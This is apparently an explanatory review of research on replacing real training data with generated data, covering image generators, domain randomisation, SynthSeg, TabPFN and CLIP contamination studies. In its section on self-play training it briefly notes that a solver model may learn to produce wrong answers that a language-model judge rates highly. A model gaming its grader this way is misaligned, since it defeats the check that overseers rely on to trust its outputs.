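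The result makes sense in terms of information theory, because generated pictures can't contain more information about the training collection than the collection itself does. A language model could add outside knowledge through its choice of prompts, but the generated set in this comparison already had a language model's captions and still performed worse.

Geng and colleagues tested on ordinary pictures and left robustness to future work, and Li and colleagues didn't include retrieval among their baselines, so it isn't known whether retrieval would also do better on unseen styles. Retrieval also requires access to the generator's training data, which many companies keep private. Even when the data are public, they can take up far more storage than the generator. LAION-2B takes up tens of terabytes, while Stable Diffusion takes up about 5 gigabytes.

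Geng and colleagues suggest that generators might be most valuable for combinations that are rare or absent in their training data, since nobody can retrieve those. A language model would need to propose similar combinations for its domains to be new, but Li and colleagues ask it for the most plausible settings, which steers it away from them.

### Do newer generators solve the problem?

Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) found in *When Pretty Isn't Useful* that newer image generators produced worse training data than older ones when the prompt was only a class name, even though image generators have improved greatly since Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used each of 13 generators released between 2022 and 2025 to draw 500 pictures for each of 200 ImageNet classes, then trained a ResNet-50 on each generator's pictures.

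| Source of the training pictures | Accuracy on real photographs | Accuracy on pictures from the same source |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 73.0% | not applicable |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (2023) | 30.5% | 51.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 (2024) | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Flux-dev (2024) | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Lumina 2.0 (2025) | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 9.9% | 97.9% |

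The classifier trained on Qwen-Image's pictures was almost perfect on new pictures from Qwen-Image but nearly useless on photographs. Newer generators follow prompts more closely and tend to place a single clear object in the centre of a plain or blurred background. Such a generator produces much the same horse every time if the prompt is only the word "horse". The researchers measured this variety with coverage, the share of real pictures with at least one generated picture nearby in CLIP's image space. Classifiers did better when coverage was high.

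Fine detail was another weakness. Generators of this kind work on a compressed version of the image. A classifier lost only 2.5 points when it was trained on real photographs that Stable Diffusion 1.5 had compressed and reconstructed. When the pictures contained only fine detail, the loss was 14 points (from 51.6% to 37.6%). Better prompts hardly helped with texture.

Giving each picture a different two- or three-sentence caption improved results, especially for the generators that had done worst with class names. Reusing 100 captions for 500 pictures made results worse again for the models that had benefited most. This supports Li and colleagues' decision to have a language model write many different prompts. But the captions in this experiment described real ImageNet photographs, and Adamkiewicz and colleagues call them a best case that is usually unavailable. A language model's invented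 descriptions of where horses appear may be less representative than captions of real horse photographs. The study also used nearly the same settings for every generator, so tuning each one separately might change the ranking.

In *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) make progress on the slowdown with larger datasets by letting the classifier influence what the generator draws. They train the classifier on an initial set of generated pictures until its accuracy stops improving, then generate more pictures that are difficult for the classifier, and repeat. They measure difficulty by the entropy of the classifier's prediction, and nudge the picture at each step of generation to increase that entropy.

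On ImageNet, this method outperformed earlier work while using an eighth as many generated pictures. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the classifier beat one trained on real photographs by up to 15%. So the early saturation is not a fixed limit, at least when the pictures are chosen to suit the classifier. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues train on no real pictures, but they need a small labelled set of real pictures to decide when to generate more.

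*Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Models for Guided Training Data Generation* reports a stronger result on 100 ImageNet classes. The generators in this 2026 paper receive a vector from a pretrained image encoder, alongside or instead of a class label. With three times as many generated pictures as real ones, the classifier beat one trained on the real set. With pictures from a generator that received only labels, the classifier never got above 68.5%. The vectors normally come from real pictures, so the result is more encouraging for people who want to extend a dataset than for people who don't have one.

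When generators are prompted with class names alone, the problem persists, and newer generators have made it worse. Varied captions, image vectors and classifier feedback all reduce it, but in these experiments each relied on some real images from the task.

### Medical and industrial pictures

Li and colleagues acknowledge that image generators do worse in specialised fields such as medical imaging. In *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains*, Zhang, Hussing and colleagues (2026) studied injury recognition after disasters, using pictures of actors and mannequins with simulated wounds. They typically got 8 to 16 usable pictures from four hours of work. Each generator they ran themselves could produce at least 2,000 images per class in under 48 hours on one graphics processor.

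One study had 362 real pictures of 211 people or mannequins, and five tasks, such as detecting severe bleeding or a head injury. For each task, the training set was expanded to 2,000 pictures per class with either one of several generators or AugMix, which makes altered copies of the real pictures. No generator consistently beat AugMix.

The test of OpenAI's gpt-image-1.5 is the most relevant because the model did not train on the real pictures. It generated pictures from 2,000 prompts that varied the person's age, gender and background, which is similar to inventing domains. With a classifier built on a fixed pretrained network, these pictures gave the best result on severe bleeding, an average recall of 82.5% across the two classes. With them, a ResNet trained end to end scored 15.2 points lower on the same task than it did with AugMix, and it also did worse on three of the other four tasks.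 Zhang and colleagues suspect that the generated wounds were exaggerated and therefore easy to detect.

A further test supports this, using about 50 of the best pictures from each of several generators. Classifiers trained on altered real pictures had 11% to 45% higher recall on the generated pictures than on comparable real ones. Pictures that a classifier can already handle are unlikely to teach it much about dirt, bad lighting or an awkward camera angle.

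The same pattern appeared with pictures of welds, where real data were less scarce. Starting from 500 real pictures per class, AugMix reached 80.5% and the best generator reached 77.8%.

Image generators can help in medicine when they are built for the task. *DermaFlux*, a 2026 paper, describes one designed for skin lesions. According to the paper, adding the generator's images to 5,000 real ones raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 71.3% to 76.1% and another network's from 63.2% to 64.7%. A hospital that wants such a generator for a new kind of scan would first need a collection of those scans to train it on.

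## Can a program that generates examples replace data?

When an image generator draws the wrong tool, the picture still gets the label from the prompt. A program that builds each example from its answer avoids this problem. If a simulator places a cube 12 centimetres from the edge of a table and then renders the scene, the label "12 centimetres" is correct by construction. The program can produce a million more scenes with different cubes, tables and lamps, but a model trained on them may not work on real photographs.

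Researchers have used program-generated examples for robot vision, brain scans and tables of numbers, and have had language models write their own exercises. The approach works only where someone already knows enough about the problem to write the program.

### Varying a simulator

In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) prepared a network for real photographs by varying an unrealistic simulator so widely that the photographs might fall within its range of variation. This method, called domain randomisation, is an alternative to making the simulator more realistic.

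Their network had to find an object's position on a table from a single camera image. For every training image, the program chose at random:

- the positions of the object and of up to ten distracting objects
- the textures of everything in view, including the robot and the floor, from plain colours, gradients and checkerboards
- the number, position and direction of the lights
- the camera's position within a box of 10 by 5 by 10 centimetres, with small changes to its angle and field of view
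- the amount of noise in the image

*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization*, a 2021 paper, writes the training objective as an average over two kinds of factor. With $f$ for the network, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{e}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y|x,e}\,\big[\ell(f(o(x,e)),y)\big]$$

where $x$ contains the relevant factors, such as the object's position, $e$ contains the irrelevant ones, such as its texture, and $o(x,e)$ is the rendered image. Each value of $e$ acts as a domain, so this is the average over a meta-distribution that nobody could compute for real domains. Here the programmer chose the distribution and can sample from it at will.

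Randomising a feature in the generated examples assumes that the feature is irrelevant to the task. A network trained on randomly coloured objects learns to ignore colour, which is fine if it has to locate a cube but not if it has to tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones.

On 480 webcam images of eight geometric objects, the average error was about 1.5 centimetres, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 on simulated images. Using two of the most accurate networks, a robot picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. Tobin and colleagues tried six combinations of training settings and report the best network, so the reported errors may be slightly too low. With enough simulated images, networks that started from random weights did nearly as well as networks pretrained on ImageNet, so this method, unlike most described so far, can do without any real images in training.

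The number of texture sets mattered more than the number of images. With 10,000 training images, accuracy fell sharply when the program used fewer than 1,000 sets. With 1,000 sets, 1,000 images worked about as well as 10,000. This fits the earlier theory, in which more examples from the same domains can't replace more domains.

The training images also needed the right kind of variation. Random textures and lights did not prepare the network for clutter. When the researchers left distracting objects out of training, the error on real images with distractors rose from 1.8 to 7.2 centimetres, while the error on real images of the object alone hardly changed (1.3 to 1.5).

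The program kept the simulated table at a fixed height and the simulated camera roughly where the real one stood. It therefore covered one laboratory's table under many conditions rather than tables in general.

### When randomisation provably works

In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) proved when a randomised simulator is enough for a robot that acts over many steps. The robot might, for example, have to push boxes across a floor of unknown friction. The simulator contains $M$ versions of the world, which differ in how the robot's actions change its situation. One version matches reality, but nobody knows which. Each training episode uses a version drawn at random, and they assume that training finds the policy $\pi$ (the rule for choosing actions) with the highest average reward.

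The sim-to-real gap is the reward that this policy loses in the real world compared with the best policy for that world. Over $H$ steps, the gap can't exceed $H$, because the reward at each step is at most 1.

Suppose some other policy loses at most $C$ in every one of the $M$ worlds. The trained policy has at least as high an average reward, so its losses over all the worlds add up to at most $MC$. No loss can be negative, so its loss in the real world is at most $MC$.

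It remains to find a policy with a small $C$. If any two worlds differ noticeably in some situation, such a policy can visit those situations first, work out which world it is in, and then act accordingly. When some worlds are too similar to tell apart, Chen and colleagues use an exploration algorithm and obtain

$$\text{Gap}=O\big(D\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)}\big)$$

where $D$ limits the expected number of steps needed to get from any situation to any other. Apart from the logarithm, a hundred times as many steps means ten times the total loss, or a tenth of the loss per step. For large enough problems, no policy can guarantee a gap below the order of $\sqrt{DMH}$, so the growth with $\sqrt H$ is unavoidable.

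The policy needs memory because it must use the results of its first few pushes to choose the later ones. It must also be able to recover from those pushes. Without a limit on $D$, the gap can grow in proportion to $H$, as it might if the robot fell down a flight of stairs while testing the floor.

Real friction can take any value in a range, so the chance of drawing exactly the right simulator is zero. The simulator then has to produce near matches often enough. If $\nu_\epsilon$ is the probability of drawing a world within distance $\epsilon$ of the real one, and the policy's reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance near reality, the bound becomes

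$$\text{Gap}\;\le\;\frac{C}{\nu_\epsilon}+L\epsilon.$$

Suppose the simulator has ten independent settings, and a near match requires each to fall within a particular tenth of its range. Then $\nu_\epsilon$ is one in ten billion and the bound is useless. Halving every range raises $\nu_\epsilon$ about a thousandfold if the narrower ranges still include the near matches. If they exclude them all, $\nu_\epsilon$ is zero and there is no guarantee.

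*Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) criticises how quickly such bounds grow with the number of simulators. It studies a method that uses recordings from the real system to choose the ranges, so the method helps only if those recordings exist.

The theorem doesn't apply to the network of Tobin and colleagues, which makes one prediction per image and can't explore. But the experiment without distractors suggests that a similar coverage condition probably applies to the network.

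### SynthSeg: brain scans from anatomical maps

The same brain tissue can appear bright or dark depending on the scanner's settings, and hospitals differ in how thick a slice of the brain each image covers. In *SynthSeg*, Billot, Greve and colleagues (2021) trained a network, using no real scans, to label the structures in brain scans of any type.

They started from anatomical maps, which record the structure at each point of a brain. For every training step, a program did the following:

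1. Pick a map at random, then rotate, stretch, shift and smoothly warp it.
2. For each structure $k$, draw an average brightness $\mu_k$ between 0 and 255 and a spread $\sigma_k$ between 0 and 35.
3. Draw the brightness of each point $v$ from the normal distribution for its structure $L(v)$, so that $G(v)\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu_{L(v)},\sigma^2_{L(v)})$.
4. Multiply the image by a smooth random field, which imitates the uneven brightness of real scans, and alter the overall contrast.
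5. Choose a random slice direction, thickness and spacing, and blur the image to match.
6. Train the network to recover the warped map from the image.

In one training image, white matter might have an average brightness of 200 and grey matter 90, while in the next they might have 40 and 160. Many of the images don't resemble anything a scanner would produce. Brightness alone doesn't identify a structure, so the network has to use shape and position. Unlike text prompts, a random range of brightness can also cover a difference between scanners that has no name.

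The program still needed real anatomy. People had drawn 20 of the 1,020 maps by hand, and software had produced the rest from real scans. Billot and colleagues also used real scans of seven people to choose the program's settings and select the final network. Those scans included T2 scans and a type used to plan deep brain stimulation, and they later reported results on both types for other people.

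The table shows Dice scores, which measure the overlap between the predicted region $A$ and the reference region $B$ as $2|A\cap B|/(|A|+|B|)$, so 1 is perfect agreement. T1, T2, proton density and FLAIR are types of MRI scan, while CT uses X-rays. The adaptation methods used unlabelled scans of the target type. SAMSEG is an older method that fits the brightness of each structure separately for every scan.

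| Test scans | Network trained on real T1 scans | Better of two adaptation methods | SAMSEG | SynthSeg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1, same collection as the hand-drawn maps | 0.91 | not tested | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| T1, seven other collections | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| T2 | unusable | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Proton density | unusable | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| FLAIR, 5 mm slices | unusable | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
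| CT, 3 mm slices | unusable | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

SynthSeg scored three points lower than the network trained on real scans when the test scans came from the collection that network was trained on, and did at least as well as every other method on the other collections. Small differences between the top scores mean little, because most of the reference maps came from software that itself scores between 0.85 and 0.88. SynthSeg's leads on proton density, FLAIR and CT scans are more convincing, because none of the scans used to choose the settings were of these types, though the CT result comes from only six people.

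The network was also accurate enough to detect disease. Billot and colleagues compared the size of the hippocampus, which shrinks in Alzheimer's disease, in 50 patients and 50 healthy people. On high-resolution T1 scans, standard software measured a difference of 1.38 standard deviations. On FLAIR scans with thick slices, SynthSeg measured 1.24 and SAMSEG 0.53.

### How wide the range should be

Generating only images that resemble the target type of scan can reduce accuracy, even when that type is known. When Billot and colleagues retrained the network for each combination of contrast and resolution, accuracy fell by an average of 2.6 points. Restricting only the resolution lowered it by 1.4 points.

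This seems to conflict with the bound of Chen and colleagues, which improves when the range narrows around reality. One explanation is that the program's description of a scan is never exactly right. Real tissue doesn't follow an exact normal distribution, for example, so a narrow range around the target may still miss the real scans, while a very wide one may include something close enough. Slightly narrower ranges (average brightness from 10 to 240 and spread from 1 to 25) made almost no difference, but much narrower ones (50 to 200 and 1 to 15) lowered performance by 2.1 points.

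A program can invent contrast this way, but anatomy is harder to invent. A single map gave Dice scores between 0.68 and 0.80, and on most test sets accuracy stopped improving after five hand-drawn maps. But random warping could not produce every kind of brain. For the 30 people with the largest ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces that expand as brain tissue is lost, adding the 1,000 software-made maps raised the score by 4.7 points. Those maps came from a wider range of people, including older people and patients with Alzheimer's disease.

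The method also worked on heart scans. After training on maps from 13 MRI scans, the network averaged 0.88 on CT scans of other people. These maps did not include the surrounding tissues, so the researchers had to derive extra regions from the brightness of the original scans.

### TabPFN: learning from random tables

Hospitals, banks and laboratories keep much of their data in tables, with a row for each patient or customer and a column for each measurement. Tables in general have no equivalent of a brain map, because a column could contain anything from blood pressure to house prices. Prior-fitted networks, of which TabPFN is the best known, instead train on tables generated by a huge variety of random processes.

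The program creates a process, uses it to generate a table, and hides the labels of some rows. The network receives all the rows and predicts the hidden labels. Training repeats these steps with a new process each time. Afterwards, a user gives the network a real table in which some rows have labels, and it predicts the missing labels in a single pass without changing its weights.

The processes are structural causal models, in which each variable depends on some of the others plus noise. A very small one might be

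$$A=\eta_1,\qquad B=\tanh(2A)+\eta_2,\qquad C=A-B+\eta_3$$

where $\eta_1$, $\eta_2$ and $\eta_3$ are random noise. The program could use $A$ and $C$ as the measurements and turn $B$ into the label. The variables stand for nothing in particular. *TabClustPFN* (2026) puts the number of synthetic datasets used to train TabPFN at about 130 million.

The training teaches the network to approximate a Bayesian prediction:

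$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal{D})=\int \pi(y\mid x)\,p(\pi\mid\mathcal{D})\,d\pi$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of labelled rows and $\pi$ is a possible process. Each process makes a prediction, and its weight depends on how well it explains the rows. Suppose there are only two processes, equally likely at first, and the labelled rows are four times as probable under the first as under the second. The weights are then 0.8 and 0.2. If the first process gives a new patient a 90% chance of having a disease and the second gives 20%, the combined prediction is $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.2=76\%$.

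The program draws processes from a distribution called the prior, which serves as the substitute meta-distribution. If a process has zero probability under the prior, its weight stays at zero whatever the rows contain.

TabPFN has to generalise from synthetic tables to real ones, and sometimes also from the user's labelled rows to rows collected under other conditions. The labelled rows help with the first, so although TabPFN is pretrained without real data, it is less data-free than SynthSeg at the time of use.

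Training on synthetic tables transfers very well to real ones. *TabPFN-3* (2026), Prior Labs' report on the version it released in May, describes a network trained only on synthetic data. On TabArena, a benchmark of 51 real datasets, the network won at least 80% of comparisons with each of three standard tree-based methods, even when those methods were tuned to each dataset. TabPFN-3 handles a million rows, up from 1,000 in the first TabPFN.

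Further training on real datasets can still help. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) reports that it widened that version's lead. It is also hard to say how much of the progress comes from better priors, because the developers often changed the network along with the prior, as *Shaping the Prior* (2026) points out for the second version.

### Processes that change over time

*Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) addressed the second kind of generalisation by making the random processes drift over time. A second causal model takes the date as its input and outputs changes to some of the first model's connections. In the small example above, the 2 in $\tanh(2A)$ might become 1.6 in the second year and 1.2 in the third. The network receives labelled rows from early periods and has to predict the labels of rows from later ones.

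Earlier attempts to extrapolate a model's weights through time learned from only one short history. This network was trained on about 30 million synthetic datasets, so it could learn how drifts tend to continue. But its predictions depend on how realistic the program's drifts are.

The researchers tested it on periods later than those in the labelled rows. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On eight synthetic datasets, its AUC was 0.844, compared with 0.749 for the strongest baseline. On ten real datasets, the AUC rose only from 0.820 to 0.822, well within the margin of error. Accuracy on the real datasets improved more clearly, from 71.2% to 73.6%, and the predicted probabilities were more reliable.

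Helli and colleagues suggest that the synthetic tests had stronger shifts and that real shifts are more complex. Another likely reason is that the synthetic tests have the kind of regular drifts that the program generates. Real data also contributed to the improvement on the real tests, since the researchers chose the method's settings using 12 other datasets, eight of them real.

### The latest versions on new groups and later dates

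TabPFN-3 added drifting processes and other out-of-distribution tasks to its prior. *Beyond IID* (2026) tested it and similar models on BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 real datasets. Some have temporal splits, in which the test rows come from later dates. Others have grouped splits, in which the test rows come from groups absent from the labelled rows, such as a new hospital. Grouped splits test domain generalisation in the sense used here.

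Models of this kind were clearly the best on half the datasets and tied for best on another fifth. They did worse than tuned conventional methods on grouped data and on tables with more than 100,000 rows. They also trailed on temporal data, but the gap was no longer statistically significant after accounting for table size.

Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (September 2026) has a prior that includes tables whose test rows come from a new group. It ranks first overall on BeyondArena. Tuned neural networks still lead on grouped, temporal and large data, though TabPFN-3.5 matches the best methods on grouped and temporal tables of up to 100,000 rows. On some of the grouped datasets, Prior Labs gave its models the column that identifies the group, which the benchmark normally removes, so that comparison isn't completely like for like.

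In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) measured how much performance nine such models lose under real shifts. In one test, they gave the models labelled rows about voters from most of the United States and tested them on voters from the South. The largest average loss of AUC was 0.060, and the shift between richer and poorer households reduced performance the most. Models that did better on familiar data generally also did better after the shift. The paper's conclusion that pretraining on real tables doesn't make models more robust is unreliable, because it counts TabPFN-3 as trained on real tables, which contradicts Prior Labs' account.

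Real data also influence these models through their developers. Grouped tables were a weakness on a real benchmark in June 2026, and by September developers had added them to the prior. This is a sensible way to improve a prior, but someone had to see real tables to learn what was missing. *Towards Reliable Scaling Laws for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) gives another reason to check against real data, since scores on synthetic and real tables led to different recommendations for balancing network size against the amount of training data.

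### Language models that write their own exercises

For some tasks, a program can't generate useful examples but can check answers. For instance, it is hard to write a program that invents interesting programming exercises, but easy to run a solution and see whether it works. A language model can invent the exercises instead.

*Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a method in which one pretrained language model both proposes and solves exercises about short programs. Suppose the model proposes a program that adds up the distinct numbers in a list, with the input [3, 3, 4]. The computer runs it to make sure that it works, is safe and always gives the same result, and records the output, 7. This can provide three kinds of exercise:

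- **Deduction:** given the program and the input, predict the output.
- **Abduction:** given the program and the output, find an input that produces it. Here [7] would be as good as [3, 3, 4].
- **Induction:** given several inputs and outputs and a short description, write the program.

The model stores valid exercises and uses some of them as examples when it proposes new ones. Even the first exercises come from the model itself.

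Training uses reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. The solver receives a reward for a correct answer, and the proposer should receive one for an exercise that is difficult but possible. A simple rule is to give the proposer a reward of $1-p$, where $p$ is the share of attempts in which the solver succeeds, but no reward if the solver never succeeds, since the exercise may be impossible. An exercise solved in eight of ten attempts then gets a reward of 0.2, and one solved in two of ten gets 0.8.

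*Dr. Zero* (2026) applies a similar scheme to questions that require searching for information. Two copies of the same language model act as proposer and solver. As the solver improves, easy questions bring the proposer less reward, so the proposer shifts to questions that take more steps of reasoning. No person writes the questions or the answers, but the system depends on an external search environment.

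### What the base model contributes

"Zero data" in these methods means that this stage of training uses no exercises or answers written by people. The base model has already learned from a lot of human text and code. If it started from random weights, its proposals would be nonsense that almost never ran, and the solver would have nothing to learn from.

The checker adds much less information. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit, so a million verdicts carry at most 125 kilobytes. Those verdicts can still be useful for identifying which of the model's existing methods work. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model sometimes produces. If the model solves a type of exercise once in a million attempts and gets ten attempts at each exercise, it will almost never receive a reward. Training on easier exercises may make harder ones solvable, so the starting model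 determines where training can begin but doesn't set a fixed limit on what the model can learn.

This matters when a model trained on programming exercises gets better at something else, such as mathematics. The mathematics is outside the distribution of the exercises, but probably not outside that of the pretraining text. The exercises may have taught a general skill, such as working through a problem step by step, or they may have made the model use mathematical knowledge it already had. A higher score on a mathematics test is consistent with either explanation. It would help to train the same base model on uninformative rewards and see how much of the improvement remains.

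A bigger problem arises when no program can check the answers. One substitute is to run the solver on the same question several times and treat its most common answer as correct. With two possible answers and nine independent attempts, the majority is right 73% of the time if each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, but only 27% of the time if each has a 40% chance.

The proposer's reward pushes it towards harder questions, where the majority answer is most likely to be wrong. The training labels, and the solver trained on them, could therefore get worse over several rounds. Running the code avoids this because the computer's answer stays correct however hard the exercise becomes.

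Researchers have nevertheless extended the approach to tasks without an exact checker. *G-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to open-ended writing, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the proposer and solver. If the judge is also a language model, its mistakes become part of the training signal, and the solver may learn to produce wrong answers that the judge rates highly.

### What must be known in advance

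All four approaches replace data with knowledge of how examples arise or how to check them.

| Approach | Known in advance | What varies | Real data still involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation for robot vision | object shapes and how a camera forms an image | textures, lights, clutter, camera position | none needed to train the network |
| SynthSeg | anatomy | brightness, resolution, scanner faults | maps made from real scans, and a few scans for choosing settings |
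| TabPFN | a prior over the processes behind tables | causal links, functions, noise | the user's labelled rows, and benchmarks that guide the prior |
| Self-set exercises | a way to check answers | the exercises | the base model's pretraining data |

The knowledge is more reliable in some cases than in others. Geometry determines where a cube appears in an image, and running a program determines its output. A prior over tables is only a guess about which processes are common, although the user's labelled rows can correct some of its mistakes. An exact checker guarantees that the answers are correct, but not that the exercises resemble the problems people care about.

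For the dogs and horses, the closest equivalent of an anatomical map would be a three-dimensional model of each animal. A program could pose the models, cover them in random textures and render them from any angle. Training on these images should make a classifier rely on shape, which sketches preserve. But the program would also need to reduce the animals to lines and distort their proportions as people do when they draw quickly. Someone would have to supply models of enough breeds and poses, much as Billot and colleagues needed maps of enough different brains. That may be manageable for two animals, but it would be much harder for the 345 classes in DomainNet.

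## Are the test domains really new to these models?

CLIP may have learned to recognise sketched horses from the internet pictures in its training data. If so, a high score on the PACS sketches is good evidence that CLIP can recognise sketches, but weak evidence that it can handle a kind of picture it wasn't trained on.

Training data can overlap with a test in two ways. In sample contamination, the training data include the test pictures or near-copies. In domain contamination, they include other pictures from the same domain, such as sketches of cats when the test consists of sketches of dogs. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so researchers study both kinds of contamination by retraining CLIP on public data, usually LAION-400M, which has about 400 million image-text pairs from the web.

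### Removing the near-copies

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) first checked for sample contamination. About 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of sketches of the ImageNet classes, had near-duplicates in the web dataset LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's own training set. CLIP's accuracy was as high as 69% on the duplicated sketches, and 35% on sketches with no similar image in LAION-400M.

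To find out how much the similar pictures mattered, they removed them and trained CLIP again. Let $s(t,x)$ be the cosine similarity between the image vectors of a test sketch $t$ and a training picture $x$. For each test sketch, they removed every web picture with

$$s(t,x)>\max_{z\in\text{ImageNet}}s(t,z).$$

For example, if the ImageNet picture closest to a test sketch of a horse has a similarity of 0.6 to it, every web picture with a similarity above 0.6 must be removed. The remaining web pictures are then no closer to the sketch than ImageNet is.

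Removing near-copies of the test images from CLIP's training data took out 8.3 million of 201 million pictures, and accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained on ImageNet alone, with the same accuracy on photographs, would be expected to get about 14%, so near-copies explain little of CLIP's advantage.

The experiment did not remove domain contamination. The filter removed sketches that closely resembled a test picture, but millions of other sketches and paintings stayed in the training set. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged this and explained that removing a whole domain would require a very accurate classifier to find its images.

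### Training CLIP on photographs only

They built such a classifier a year later. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), the procedure was as follows:

1. Take a version of LAION-400M without duplicates, which leaves about 200 million pictures.
2. Label 19,000 of them by hand as photographs, renditions or ambiguous. Renditions are sketches, paintings and graphics with flat or simplified textures.
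3. Train classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled pictures, and make them so strict that 98% of the pictures they accept in a validation set really belong to the domain.
4. Use the classifiers to extract 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions, leaving out everything doubtful.
5. Train CLIP from scratch on the 57 million photographs, and compare it with CLIP models trained on other sets of the same size.

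The table gives average accuracy on five photographic test sets and seven sets of renditions, including ImageNet-Sketch and the DomainNet sketches, paintings and quick drawings. The cleaned versions leave out pictures from the wrong domain.

| Training set (57 million pictures) | Photographs | Renditions | Photographs, cleaned | Renditions, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 36.9% | 22.0% | 39.7% | 17.8% |
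| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of the web pictures | 37.6% | 40.7% | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by about half, while accuracy on photographs hardly changed. The missing renditions must account for most of the drop, because swapping 13 million of the training photographs for renditions brought the accuracy back (middle row). This comparison matters because a strict classifier might also have selected unusually plain photographs, which could make the model worse in general.

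Cleaning the tests changed the results because several of them mixed photographs with renditions. At least 5% of the pictures in ImageNet-R, a collection of art and other renditions, belonged to the opposite domain, as did at least 5% of those in several DomainNet domains. Part of the photographs-only model's score on the original tests therefore came from recognising photographs.

The classifiers also explained the earlier result. Removing near-copies of six test sets left a collection in which at least 6.4% of the pictures were still renditions, compared with at least 7.9% before.

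CLIP does generalise to a new style, but much less than its usual scores suggest. The model trained only on photographs scored 17.8% on renditions. Guessing would score less than 1%, because these tests have hundreds of classes. Models that started with more photographs also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2024) trained only one of the smaller CLIP designs, on at most 57 million pictures. On most of the cleaned rendition tests, the photographs-only model had about 40% of the accuracy of a model trained on a random sample. This ratio stayed about the same from 4 million pictures to 57 million, which is some reason to expect the same at 400 million, though nobody has checked. At 98% precision, about a million pictures in the training set may not have been photographs, so a perfectly clean set might give a slightly lower score. They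 also studied only the boundary between photographs and renditions. They expect the finding to hold for other domains, but many of those would be harder to separate.

### Known objects in a known style

A web collection that contains sketched cats and photographed dogs includes both the sketch style and dogs, even if it has no sketched dogs. If CLIP can combine the two, that would help explain why it did so well after near-copies were removed. Such compositional generalisation is easier in theory than handling a style that never occurred in the collection.

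In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested both abilities. They trained small CLIP models from scratch on captioned ImageNet photographs and selected parts of DomainNet. Every model was tested on the same sketches, from classes it had seen in photographs, and had to choose among all 345 DomainNet classes.

| Added to the photographs in training | Accuracy on the test sketches |
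|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Clip art, infographics, paintings and quick drawings | 30.1% |
| Sketches of other DomainNet classes | 19.2% |
| The four other domains and sketches of other DomainNet classes | 28.1% |
| The four other domains and sketches of things outside DomainNet | 36.9% |
| The four other domains and sketches of all DomainNet classes, including the tested ones | 44.3% |

The second row is the strongest evidence here that varied training data help with a style that is really new. The model had seen no DomainNet sketches, yet adding four other styles closed about 43% of the gap between training on photographs and training on sketches of the tested classes. (Clip art and quick drawings have a good deal in common with sketches, of course. The researchers found that some added domains helped much more than others, and a few slightly reduced accuracy.)

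Adding sketches of only some classes slightly hurt performance. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model was learning a shortcut. If all the sketches in training show cats or cars, the model may learn that any sketch must be one of those, and label a sketched dog "cat". To test this, they replaced the sketches with ones of things outside the 345 possible answers. Accuracy rose from 28.1% to 36.9%, which supports their explanation. Adding sketches of horses to the training set is therefore risky if no sketches of dogs are available.

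Even with all the other domains in training, the model generalised poorly to quick drawings of new classes. It got 50.7% on classes it had seen as quick drawings, but 1.7% on classes it had seen only in other domains. The researchers first suspected that captions naming the style encouraged CLIP to keep quick drawings apart from other pictures. Training with captions that left out the style brought the image vectors closer together, but accuracy on the unseen classes was still only 0.7%. Inside the network, quick drawings shared fewer neurons and connections with the other domains. Bringing the final vectors closer together was evidently not enough if the network computed them in different ways.

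These models trained on half a million to 10 million pictures, so the percentages don't apply to the full-sized CLIP. The pattern was the same with three sets of photographs and several network designs. Kempf and colleagues also suggest that compositional generalisation could explain the result of Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), because sketches of many other things remained in the training data. They say this needs further analysis.

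CLIP seems to be better at combining objects than at combining an object with a style. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, looked for test pictures whose objects had each appeared in the pretraining data, but never all together. When the task was to find a picture from its caption, CLIP did almost as well on these as on familiar combinations. Its success depended on the geometric mean of the objects' frequencies,

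$$f_{\text{avg}}=(f_1f_2\cdots f_n)^{1/n}.$$

If one object appeared 100 times and another appeared a million times, the geometric mean of their counts is 10,000, while the ordinary average is about 500,000. A rare object therefore lowers the combination's geometric mean much more than its ordinary average.

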